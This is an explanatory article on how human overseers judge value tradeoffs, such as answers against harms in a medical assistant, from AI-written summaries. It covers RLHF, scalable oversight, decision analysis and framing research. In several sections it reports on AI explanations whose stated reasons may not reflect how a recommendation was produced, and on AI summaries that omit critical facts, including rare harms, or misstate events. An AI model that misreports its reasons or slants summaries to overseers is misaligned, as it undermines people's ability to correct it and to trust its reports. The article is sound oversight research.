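# Judging value tradeoffs from AI-generated explanations

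## What are people asked to judge, and why from an AI's explanation?

Judging value tradeoffs from AI-generated explanations is a problem in AI oversight. It arises when people must decide whether an AI system's work is acceptable but cannot inspect the work themselves, so they rely mainly on an AI's explanation of it. The decision depends partly on facts and partly on which of several conflicting values should take priority, a question that facts cannot settle. Research on the problem comes from machine learning, decision analysis and the psychology of judgment. AI developers have a practical stake in it because they use human judgments to shape how their models behave.

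Some officials already use AI-written summaries to make decisions. Since April 2026, the British Home Office, which rules on asylum claims, has had a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the ministry checked 203 of these summaries and 45 failed. Claimants can correct the interview record, but they never see the summary.

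### Values in conflict

A value tradeoff is a choice in which getting more of one thing people care about means getting less of another. In formal methods for such choices, decision analysts use the term for the amount of gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another (Keeney, *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, 2002). With AI assistants, helpfulness often conflicts with harmlessness. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of how language models prioritize between values, defines helpfulness as solving the user's stated task effectively, and harmlessness as avoiding physical, psychological, cyber or social harm. For example, an assistant that refused every medical question would avoid causing harm through its answers but fail to help the people asking.

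In an invented example, a developer compares two versions of a medical assistant over 10,000 conversations. Version A answers 9,500 questions and contributes to 6 serious harms, while version B answers 8,000 and contributes to 2. A panel has to choose which version to put into use. Its members can't read the conversations, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each, so they get a one-page summary, written by an AI, of what the two versions did.

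Choosing A over B means 1,500 more answered questions and 4 more serious harms, so the break-even rate is 375 extra answers for each extra harm. Someone who would give up more than 375 answers to prevent one serious harm should pick B, and someone who would give up fewer should pick A. The panel still has to judge how many answers a serious harm is worth, because that can't be calculated from these figures.

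The sum also counts all answers as equal and all harms as equal, though they may differ. The 2,000 questions that version B leaves unanswered could come from people who are idly curious or from people with chest pain, and the harms could be reversible or permanent. These are value-relevant features, which are facts about an option that would change someone's verdict on it if they knew them. Which facts qualify depends on the person. A panel member who worries most about patients without a doctor will want to know where version B sends the people it turns away, while a colleague may not care.

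The page can contain two kinds of explanation, which are easy to confuse. An explanation of the options describes what each version involves and what would follow from choosing it. An example is "Version B declined most questions about drug doses," which somebody could in principle check against the conversations. An explanation of the AI's reasons gives the AI's account of why it recommends or chose something, such as "I recommend version B because serious harm cannot be undone." Reading all 10,000 conversations would not show whether that account is true, because it concerns how the AI arrived at its recommendation. A page can therefore describe both versions accurately and still misreport why the AI prefers one of them.

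### How a rating trains a model

A mistake in the panel's verdict can affect more than the choice of which version to release, because verdicts like this one can also become training data. A rater is a person whose judgments of AI outputs are used to train or test a model. The standard way to train on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error against a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for that reward, and having a person score every attempt is impractical when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead collected a modest number of human judgments and fitted a model to them, which then computed the reward. People were asked for comparisons, which they found easier to give than scores in some domains.

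With language models it goes as follows. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, assigns each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' picks. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Developers then train the assistant against the reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the assistant improves in steps that keep it close to the model it started from. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved assistant's answers.

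Most of the scoring therefore happens without people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, describes a practice stage that used 137,000 prompts from an existing dataset and 369,000 generated by a model, with rewards based on the reward model's scores. This saves a great deal of labor, but it also spreads mistakes, because a comparison records only which response won, not why it won or what the rater knew. If the medical panel picks version B because the page left something out, the reward model receives the same data point as if a fully informed panel had chosen it, and applies it to cases no panel will see.

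AI models now do some of the rating, but human raters are still involved. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as work the company gives to people on data platforms.

### Work too long or too technical to read

A rater can compare two short answers in about a minute, but judging a summary of a whole book can take far longer. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) met this problem early, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, when they wanted to train a model to summarize entire books. If raters had needed to read each book first, every data point would have cost more than 50 times as much. So the researchers cut the book into passages, had the model summarize each one, and then had it summarize the summaries until one covered the whole book. Above the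 bottom level, raters compared candidate summaries against the shorter summaries underneath, so they didn't need to read the book.

The method produced sensible summaries, and for about 5 percent of books they matched the quality of human-written ones. The method's summaries also often left out important details. The best human-written summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions that politics kept him away from home and strained his marriage. The trained model's best summary starts with his election victory in 2008 and mentions neither. Wu and colleagues point out that someone with access to all the levels can trace a fact in the final summary back to the original text. This helps, but only with facts that made it into the summary.

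Other work is short enough to read but still hard to judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online participants used web research to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Across all 1,918 sentences, individual human ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time, and an AI that searched the web for evidence was right 87.7 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Human raters could still help on some sentences, which a developer who saw only the overall figures might miss. The researchers could look up the right answers to these questions afterward, but the medical panel's question has no such answer.

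Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not evaluate unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand." It also reports that, on tasks that specialists could do but ordinary people could not, participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone.

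The amount of AI-produced work may overwhelm people before its difficulty does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this case in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, citing reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and another researcher who has a second copy of the model read what the first one produced. The same habit is spreading to AI safety research. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension means nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch AI systems' errors, so a human reviewer at the end of the process is a weaker safeguard than it looks. When people stop reading the work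 itself, they read AI-written text about it instead.

### The 2019 proposal

By 2019 AI researchers were training systems on people's answers to questions about what they want, and some had proposed helping people answer by showing them arguments generated by AI. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, argued for experiments to test how well people would judge under such schemes. They assumed that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, but that people can often say which of two particular outcomes is better. Developers would ask people many such questions, train a model on the answers, and then optimize the AI to score well according to that model.

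All of this depends on the quality of people's answers, and Irving and Askell gave several reasons to expect poor ones. People have biases, such as favoring their own group, and they tend to answer by quick intuition when slower thought would work better. They also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, can require knowing both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more reasoning than a person can manage. Sometimes the right answer depends on the customs of a particular community. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the paper also mentions that including the word "morally" in a question can change how wrong people judge an action to be.

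As a remedy, Irving and Askell examined changing the question people answer. Instead of "Do you prefer A or B?", a rater would be asked "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" A machine would supply S, perhaps through a debate between two AIs. The aim was to get closer to the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call that end state reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell were unsure that the concept is well defined for actual people, whose moral judgments do not come from a rational core with errors added to it.

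They also acknowledged that arguments could make matters worse, because a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed will reward whichever argument confirms it. They expected machine arguments to help strong judges reach sound conclusions they could not have reached alone, and to lead weak judges further astray. They did not claim to know which group most people belong to, and they presented the dividing line itself as an intuition.

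In 2019, AI could not argue in ordinary language about anything difficult, so Irving and Askell called for social scientists and proposed experiments in which people played the AIs' part and researchers watched how well a human judge did. They had tried a few informally. In one, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, one of them lying on purpose, and the lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never found out. In a later debate on a different question, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. These two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that a judge who can ask questions is better off than one who can only read, like the medical panel with its one page.

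Current models write fluent arguments on any subject, so experimenters no longer need people to stand in for the AI. Research on the people who judge these arguments has moved more slowly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the cognitive and social properties of human judgments as "strikingly under-examined," even though alignment training depends on them at every stage. The research agenda in AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the reasons raters can introduce systematic error into training.

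### From the conversations to the verdict

In the medical case, five steps separate what happened in the 10,000 conversations from the panel's decision. Each can fail on its own, so a page may mislead even if every sentence on it is true.

- Selection: the AI chooses which facts go on the page, and may drop the one that would have changed a panel member's mind.
- Wording: "three times as many serious harms" and "four more serious harms in 10,000 conversations" describe the same difference between A and B, and may not get the same verdict.
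- Stated reasons: the page may give a reason for its recommendation that had no part in producing it.
- The reader's confidence: a clear, well-organized page can make panel members surer of their choice without making the choice any better.
- The reader's own weighing: panel members may skip it and adopt the AI's preference. In the trial behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts went with the option that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favor 86 percent of the time.

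## Can the AI supply the facts and leave the weighing to people?

The medical panel's problem suggests an obvious split in which the AI reports what each version does and people decide how much each difference matters. Decision analysts have long divided work this way, with human experts in the AI's place. The British civil service's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) has subject matter experts advise on how well each option performs, without expressing preferences in that role, while a separate group of stakeholders supplies the preferences. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) suggests a similar arrangement for scientific projects that serve the public, with scientists scoring the projects and stakeholder representatives setting the weights.

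### Scores and weights

In the standard method, people first list the attributes they care about. Each option gets a score on each attribute, usually from 0 for the worst level to 100 for the best. Each attribute gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The overall value of an option is then

V = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the option's performance on attribute i, vᵢ converts that performance into a score, and wᵢ is the weight. Experts can supply the xᵢ. The conversion vᵢ already depends on preferences, because the same improvement can matter more at one level than at another. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response centre, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls per hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

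Inexperienced analysts often get the weights wrong by asking people which attribute is most important. A supplement to the British Treasury's manual on appraising public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates the mistake with the purchase of a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should count for little in choosing between them. In swing weighting, participants avoid the mistake by judging how much it matters to move from the worst option to the best on each attribute. They rate the most important of these swings 100 and rate the others against it, then divide each rating by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

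The panel has two swings to compare, from 8,000 answers to 9,500 and from 6 serious harms to 2. Version A scores 100 on answers and 0 on harms, and version B the reverse. Suppose one member thinks avoiding the four harms matters twice as much as gaining the 1,500 answers. Her weights are 2/3 for harms and 1/3 for answers, so B wins by 67 to 33. These weights imply that one harm is as important to her as 750 answers. Now suppose version B had contributed to five harms instead of two. Choosing B would then avoid only one harm, equivalent to 750 answers for her, while choosing A would still gain 1,500 answers. Her weights would reverse and A would win by 67 to 33, although she cares about safety as much as before.

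Once the scores exist, anyone can change the weights and see how the result changes. In the Treasury supplement's worked example, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50 to 60 percent, and lowering two others, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. An AI could run thousands of such variations and show the panel which of its disagreements affect the result.

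### When adding up is invalid

The formula works only if the rate at which a person trades one attribute for another stays the same whatever the level of a third. Decision analysts call this mutual preferential independence. According to the Government Analysis Function, the practical warning sign is a person who won't state a preference because "it depends." For example, a panel member might say that how bad an unanswered question is depends on whether version B refers the person to a doctor. Choosing a better attribute often fixes the problem. Here the AI could count the people who ended up with neither an answer nor a referral.

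Sometimes the formula itself has to change. Health economists measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life by a factor for its quality. Morton explains that adding the two would give a treatment credit for excellent health even if it did not extend life.

Adding also lets a good result on one attribute make up for a bad result on another, and some people reject that for some attributes. A panel member might refuse any version that had contributed to a death, however many questions it answered. Analysts can set a minimum acceptable level and remove the options that fall below it before adding. The panel would decide whether to set a minimum and where, and the AI would report whether either version falls below it.

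### The break-even rate

With only two attributes, the panel can skip the scores and use the break-even rate of 375 unanswered questions per serious harm. A person should prefer A only if they think one serious harm matters less than 375 unanswered questions.

An AI can write that sentence without recommending either version, because it is equally true for readers who choose A and readers who choose B. The rate also shows which disagreements affect the choice. If one member equates a harm with 500 answers and another with 5,000, both should pick B and have no need to argue, even though their values are far apart. Members at 300 and 500 do need to argue, because the rate falls between their values.

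American regulators use the same device for benefits they can't price. Sunstein (2014) recommends it in *The Limits of Quantification*, written after he spent three years running the White House office that reviews federal regulations. One example is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation projected costs of $546 million to $620 million and measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead, citing harms it had not priced, such as the danger to very young children and the lifelong anguish of parents who run over their own child. Sunstein writes that on most reasonable assumptions, measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of costs, so the break-even question is whether the unpriced benefits were worth that much. When an agency can't answer that question, he wants it to state the conditions under which the benefits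 would justify the costs, which he calls "conditional justification."

Six harms and two harms are small counts, so a small factual error can change the break-even rate a lot. If one of version A's six turned out to be a mistake, the rate would rise from 375 to 500, and if the AI had missed two of version A's harms, it would fall to 250. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, worries most about rare disasters. The most likely level of harm may be well below the break-even point while there is still a small chance of harm far above it, and agencies have a poor record of imagining such cases. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that version A has a hidden fault that would contribute to another 1,000 harms. That adds 10 expected harms to the 4, and the break-even rate drops to about 107 answers. The most likely number of extra harms would still be four, so a page that gave only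 that number would mislead the panel badly. Farber also fears that the method's simplicity makes its numbers look more reliable than they are.

### Values laundering

The strongest case for keeping the weighing with people comes from administrative law, the law that governs public agencies. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) expects AI to help a good deal with routine decisions, such as whether an applicant meets the criteria for a benefit. He sees the most serious risks where agencies have to balance values, such as drug safety against patients' access to drugs. He argues that AI should clarify the decision in these cases. It could bring out the tradeoffs, identify who wins and loses under each policy, and present the choice in terms that democratic institutions can evaluate. An AI that resolved the tradeoff itself would risk "values laundering", or hiding a value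 choice behind an appearance of neutral calculation.

If the panel's page said "Version B scores 67 and version A scores 33," the scores would look like measurements, but they would come entirely from somebody's view that four harms matter twice as much as 1,500 answers. Printing the break-even rate instead would leave that judgment to the reader.

Only part of Caputo's argument applies to AI companies. He objects that technical systems can't supply democratic legitimacy, but nobody elected the medical panel either. His argument still supports a narrower demand, that people be able to see where a value choice was made and dispute it. He also notes that scientific advisers have faced the same charge of passing off political choices as science, so replacing the AI with human experts would not remove the problem.

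There is also a practical argument. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) studied surveys that ask the public to put a money value on environmental damage. They conclude that most people are neither technical experts nor good at learning technical material, so a good method should let people express their values without first mastering the science. Likewise, the panel can have views about serious harm without reading 10,000 conversations.

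### Who names the attributes

Leaving only the weighing to people assumes that someone has already decided what to score, and that decision is also a value judgment. If the AI lists only "questions answered" and "serious harms," no choice of weights will account for the fact that version B mostly turns away people who have no doctor.

Gregory and colleagues make this complaint about environmental surveys, where the attributes usually come from experts or the people writing the questionnaire. They would first ask the affected public what matters to them, in three to ten groups of three to seven people each, chosen to cover the range of views. The death of many fish, for example, can mean ugly beaches, lost genetic diversity and lost fishing jobs, and the survey should cover whichever of these matter to people. The developer of the medical assistant could also consult patients and doctors before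 the AI writes its page.

That answers much of the objection. However, Morton reports that people are often unsure of their own objectives, even in decisions that matter to them. Nobody can ask about a pattern that shows up only in conversations they haven't read, either. So the AI will have to suggest some attributes. If the panel can add or remove attributes, the AI has less influence over which ones are used, though still a good deal.

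### "Harm" is partly a verdict

Even a list that everyone accepts may contain words that both describe and evaluate. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that values are entangled with so many facts that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building a model. Their example is a rule that mentions gender, which works only if the AI recognizes gender reliably. Several commercial gender classifiers were wrong about white men 1 percent of the time but about black women up to 34 percent of the time.

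To count "serious harms", the AI must decide which harms are serious as well as recognize them. Suppose two of version A's six harms were panic attacks that followed correct but blunt answers. A member who doesn't consider those serious would count four harms for A against two for B, and her break-even rate would be 750 answers instead of 375. The AI's decision about whether to include the panic attacks would therefore halve or double the rate, even though counting was supposed to be the factual part of the job.

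The best reply is to replace the loaded word with something countable. For the beaches, Gregory and colleagues suggest the number of dead fish per acre. The medical page could report hospital admissions, delayed diagnoses and panic attacks separately, and let readers decide which are serious. This works less well for a value like dignity. An AI could count condescending replies, but calling a reply condescending is also partly an evaluation. Sunstein shows that a price doesn't settle the matter either. Even if people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year for independent access to public bathrooms, the access may not be worth $200, since willingness to pay can be a poor measure of how much it would improve their lives.

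So facts can be only partly separated from values. It still helps to know how much a disputed definition changes the rate. A member who values avoiding one harm as much as 5,000 answers should choose B under either definition, and so doesn't need to settle the argument about panic attacks.

### Values that people refuse to price

Some people won't trade at all. Satterfield reports that environmental surveys draw "protest zeros" and impossibly high amounts, which some researchers read as signs of protected values, meaning values that people will not trade off or price. In one study that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35 percent of respondents refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or said zero, even though they indicated on other scales that they valued it strongly.

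Sunstein accepts that there are many kinds of human goods and that dignity is not equivalent to a sum of money, but he argues that making a decision still means assigning dignity some value. By picking B, the panel gives up 1,500 answers to avoid four harms, whether or not anyone states an exchange rate.

He is right that the panel can't avoid choosing, but its choice may not reveal a rate at which it would trade harm for convenience. A doctor who votes against A because medicine must not injure some patients for the convenience of others is following a rule, and she would vote the same way if the rate were 3,750. The analysis should record her view as an absolute limit, because "more than 375" would misreport it. She still has to say what that limit is, since version B contributed to two serious harms and a rule against any harm would exclude both versions.

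### Preferences that form during the question

This division also assumes that people already have weights, or at least preferences from which an analyst can infer them. But psychologists have good evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the research. In an early study at a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. One bet gave a high chance of a modest win and the other a low chance of a large win. For a typical pair, 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet then put a higher selling price on the riskier one. Economists reproduced the finding while trying to discredit it.

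In another of Slovic's examples, researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programs, and 67 percent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 percent of those answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. The break-even question, "How many answers is one harm worth?", also asks people to fill in a number, so a panel could vote for B and still state rates that favor A. Slovic argues that choosing draws people toward the attribute that gives them the best reason, such as saving lives, while filling in a number makes them calculate.

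The numbers people give when weighing values may not reflect stable preferences. Gregory and colleagues describe a study in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, set at $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, so the implied values were about $910,000 and $8,900. Both groups ordered the causes in nearly the same way. They seem to have had a fairly stable sense of which deaths were worse, but not of what any death was worth in money. Preferences can also shift while people are deciding and then shift back. Simon et al. (2008) found that such changes had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

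Gregory and colleagues accept all this and conclude that the people who design the questions should help build a defensible statement of value rather than try to uncover one that already exists. They would break the problem into parts and check the answers against each other. For example, someone who says that one change is twice as good as a second, and the second four times as good as a third, should agree that the first is eight times as good as the third. The panel could do something similar by asking each member for both a choice and a rate, pointing out any conflict and letting the member think again. Economists did eventually eliminate the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and the panel will never get feedback showing that its rate was wrong.

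This is the most serious objection to the division because it applies to the weighing, which was supposed to be left to people. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher MacLean about medical consent. If patients form their preferences while a doctor informs and questions them, the doctor is helping to make those preferences, and has to do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An AI that writes the panel's page is in the doctor's position even if it never recommends anything, because its wording alone can change the verdict. This is not a reason to let the AI set the weights. If there is no true preference to find, the AI's weights would be no closer to one, and the panel would have had no part in forming them.

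### Judgments that people cannot put into words

Asking for attributes and weights may also make people judge worse. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined a search through possible sequences of moves with a neural network that rated positions. A person can follow a sequence of moves, but no one could spell out the reasons for the network's ratings, which came from an enormous number of games. Much human expertise is probably hard to spell out in the same way, and a Go master who had to justify every move to a novice would play worse.

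On the medical panel, an emergency nurse with twenty years' experience might feel that version A is unsafe. When pressed for a reason, she might give one that didn't cause the feeling. If a colleague then refutes that reason, she might give up a judgment that was better than the argument against it. Irving and Askell concede in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people may be unable to report the reasoning behind their intuitions about values, which is partly why they proposed asking for verdicts on particular cases.

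Go masters, however, have won games, and anyone can look up the results. Seeing what happened to her patients has similarly tested the nurse's sense of which symptoms are dangerous, but nothing has tested her sense of how many unanswered questions would be as bad as one harm. Her intuition therefore deserves more trust about what version A will do than about how to weigh those effects.

On the other side, Gregory and colleagues cite a 1977 review by Dawes that recommended trusting values assembled from separate parts over overall impressions, partly because simple combinations of judged parts had accurately predicted wholes that were already known. People who judge a complicated thing as a whole also tend to use fewer cues than they say they do. But a test against known wholes has the same limitation as the Go example, because we don't know the right total when weighing harms against answers.

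When a gut verdict differs from the weighted total, it is worth finding out why. Under the Treasury supplement, participants compare the ranking with what they expected before going further. The nurse's unease might lead the panel to ask about version A's six harms and learn that five involved the same drug, a problem the developer could fix. If the panel finds no explanation, it has to choose between her judgment and the weighted total, and the formula can't help it choose.

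## How do a summary's omissions and wording change the verdict?

People can weigh only the facts they are given, and the AI chooses both which facts the panel reads and how they are worded.

### What summaries leave out

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarize two short animated clips, five times per clip. In both clips, a red car reaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips differ mainly in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. The instructions asked for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words. On average, the 20 summaries left out 51.6 percent of the central details, and 19 never mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a detailed account of the study, every summary contained between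 7 and 21 mistakes, and one stated that the pedestrian did not enter the roadway.

Lack of space can't explain this, since 300 words is plenty for 25 seconds of film. But two clips and one prompt are too small a test to establish 95 percent as the general rate at which AI summaries miss the point. Video may also be harder for these systems than text. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) rated AI summaries of 120 clips and found that 37.5 percent were high quality. Another 28.3 percent were low quality, meaning that missing or invented facts badly misrepresented the event.

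Newer models do much better with text, at least until something pushes them to be brief. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often AI answers in 100 scenarios lacked an item that was critical to the user's decision. When the AI's stored notes about the user were neutral, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 left out a critical item in 4 percent of answers, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 16 percent. A stored belief that the user prefers short answers raised these rates, by an amount that depended on how the belief had entered memory. The highest rates were 12 percent for GPT-6 Luna, 14 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93 percent for Gemini. Nearly all of these answers gave no sign that anything had been left out. A one-page limit puts similar pressure on the medical summary, although the panel at least knows about the limit.

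The second half of Sim and colleagues' study tested a false detail rather than a missing one. Participants watched one of the clips and read a summary of it one or two days later. The researchers had edited AI-written text so that some summaries described the sign in the clip and others described the wrong sign. When asked to choose between the two signs, 83.6 percent of those who read the accurate summary picked the right one, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read the false one. Participants had not forgotten the whole clip, since 96.6 percent still knew whether the scene took place by day or by night. The researchers found the same effect when participants knew that an AI had written the summary.

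Other experiments suggest that the effect is real but varies. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested 432 people with an AI-generated police report. The researchers found that errors in the report distorted people's memory and impressions of the incident, and that two safeguards partly protected against this. In an experiment covered in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a misleading chatbot clearly produced false memories, while the slight increase from a misleading written summary could have been due to chance.

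These findings matter more for the developer's own staff than for the medical panel, which has no memory of the conversations for the page to distort. Staff might read a few hundred conversations and later approve the page because it matches what they remember. By then, the page may have changed their memory of the conversations, so they should check the page against the transcripts.

### Rare cases and minority views

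Some omissions occur because summaries normally give more space to common things than to rare ones. Version A's four extra harms occurred in 0.04 percent of the conversations, so a strictly proportional 500-word summary would give them a fifth of a word.

Summaries of public opinion have a similar problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people whether they considered their opinion a minority one, then had several models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time. On both questions it examined, every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The study attributes this partly to how few people held minority views on tariff policy, which made the models more likely to overlook them.

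Summaries may also drop some kinds of content no matter who expresses it. *DOCKET* (2026) compared public comments on proposed US agency rules with comments that language models wrote while playing the same kinds of people and organizations. Procedural points made up 60 percent of the models' claims and 16 percent of the human ones. Claims from personal experience almost vanished, at 0.8 percent of what the models wrote. The models were writing comments rather than summarizing them, so this is only indirect evidence about what summaries omit. But a summary with the same imbalance would give the panel a lot of detail about version B's policy on drug doses and very little about what happened to a man with chest pain when version B turned him away.

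Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which helps small groups find common ground on political and social questions, has a better record of representing dissent. Each member writes an opinion, and the AI drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one it predicts would win a vote. It then revises that statement using the members' critiques. In Tessler, Bakker and colleagues' *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), groups were less divided after this process, while people who only shared their opinions with each other were not. The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues also report that the statements gave dissenting voices a prominent place instead of just siding with the majority.

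Two differences could explain why dissent survived here and not in the summaries of 1,000 opinions. One dissenter in a group of five supplies a fifth of the text, which is hard to overlook. People who see the draft can also complain if it omits what they wrote. The patients in the 10,000 conversations never see the panel's page, just as British asylum claimants never see the summaries of their interviews. The developer could get some of the same benefit by showing a draft to a few of the patients who came to harm, or to those version B turned away.

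The Habermas Machine would still be a poor model for the page itself. It searches for a statement that the whole group will endorse. The easiest way to get one may be to leave out the points that divide people, but a panel that has to choose between answers and harms needs to see those points.

### The same facts in different words

In the best-known experiment on wording, Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), people were asked to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72 percent chose the certain program. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 percent chose the certain program, though it was the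 same one. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change of verdict caused by describing the same facts in different words.

Expertise doesn't prevent wording from changing people's choices. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, graduate students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of living five years, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, while none died during radiation treatment. When the figures gave the number of people alive at each stage, 18 percent of participants chose radiation, compared with 44 percent when the figures gave the number dead. The wording affected doctors about as much as patients.

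A verdict also depends on whether people see the options together. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger. People who saw only one offered more for the smaller, $24 against $20. Hsee's explanation is that people can tell a torn cover is bad without a comparison, but most don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number of entries has little effect on their offers unless they see both.

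Like the number of entries, "six serious harms in 10,000 conversations" is hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who reads only about version A can't easily tell whether six is good or terrible for a medical assistant, but can see that answering 95 percent of questions is impressive. Someone who reads only about version B will notice that it failed to answer one question in five, and may not realize that two harms is comparatively few. A would therefore probably do better if raters scored the versions separately than if they compared them directly. A developer that switched from comparisons to separate scores might get a different winner from people with the same values.

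Extra information may reduce framing effects, but the evidence is thin. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave 198 students problems like the disease one and let them open up to four cards with further facts, such as side effects and the worst case. The students' choices differed by 19 percentage points between gain and loss wording when they opened at most one card, but showed no clear difference when they opened more. However, the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may already have been more careful, and everyone saw the gain problems first.

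Wording can change what people believe happened as well as how they weigh it. In a 1974 experiment that SmarterArticles recounts, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. People who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other estimated higher speeds than people who were asked the same question with "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to remember broken glass, although the films showed none.

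### How often AI summaries change the framing

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often AI-written news summaries push an interpretation. It covered 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, each written by one of 27 systems and labeled as framed or not framed. A framed summary steers the reader toward one reading of the event, for example by assigning blame, choosing evaluative words or leaving something out. One human-written summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The AI summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals", which adds drama and doesn't name the animals.

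Three OpenAI models applied the labels by majority vote, and linguists checked 320 of them. When the models voted "framed", the experts agreed 77.8 percent of the time, and they also found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the models had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each "framed" label as 0.778 and each "not framed" label as 0.163, and averaged them:

framing rate = 0.778 × (share labeled framed) + 0.163 × (share labeled not framed).

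A system with half its summaries labeled as framed would get a rate of 47 percent. On this measure, human-written summaries scored about 53 percent for political news and 31 percent for health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 often exceeded the human rate, and nearly all of them did in political news.

The comparison with human writers is less reliable than it looks. The experts checked only AI-written summaries, so the correction may not fit the human ones, and the AI systems are several generations old. Still, if BBC journalists frame about half of their political summaries, replacing the AI with a person would not guarantee the panel a summary free of framing.

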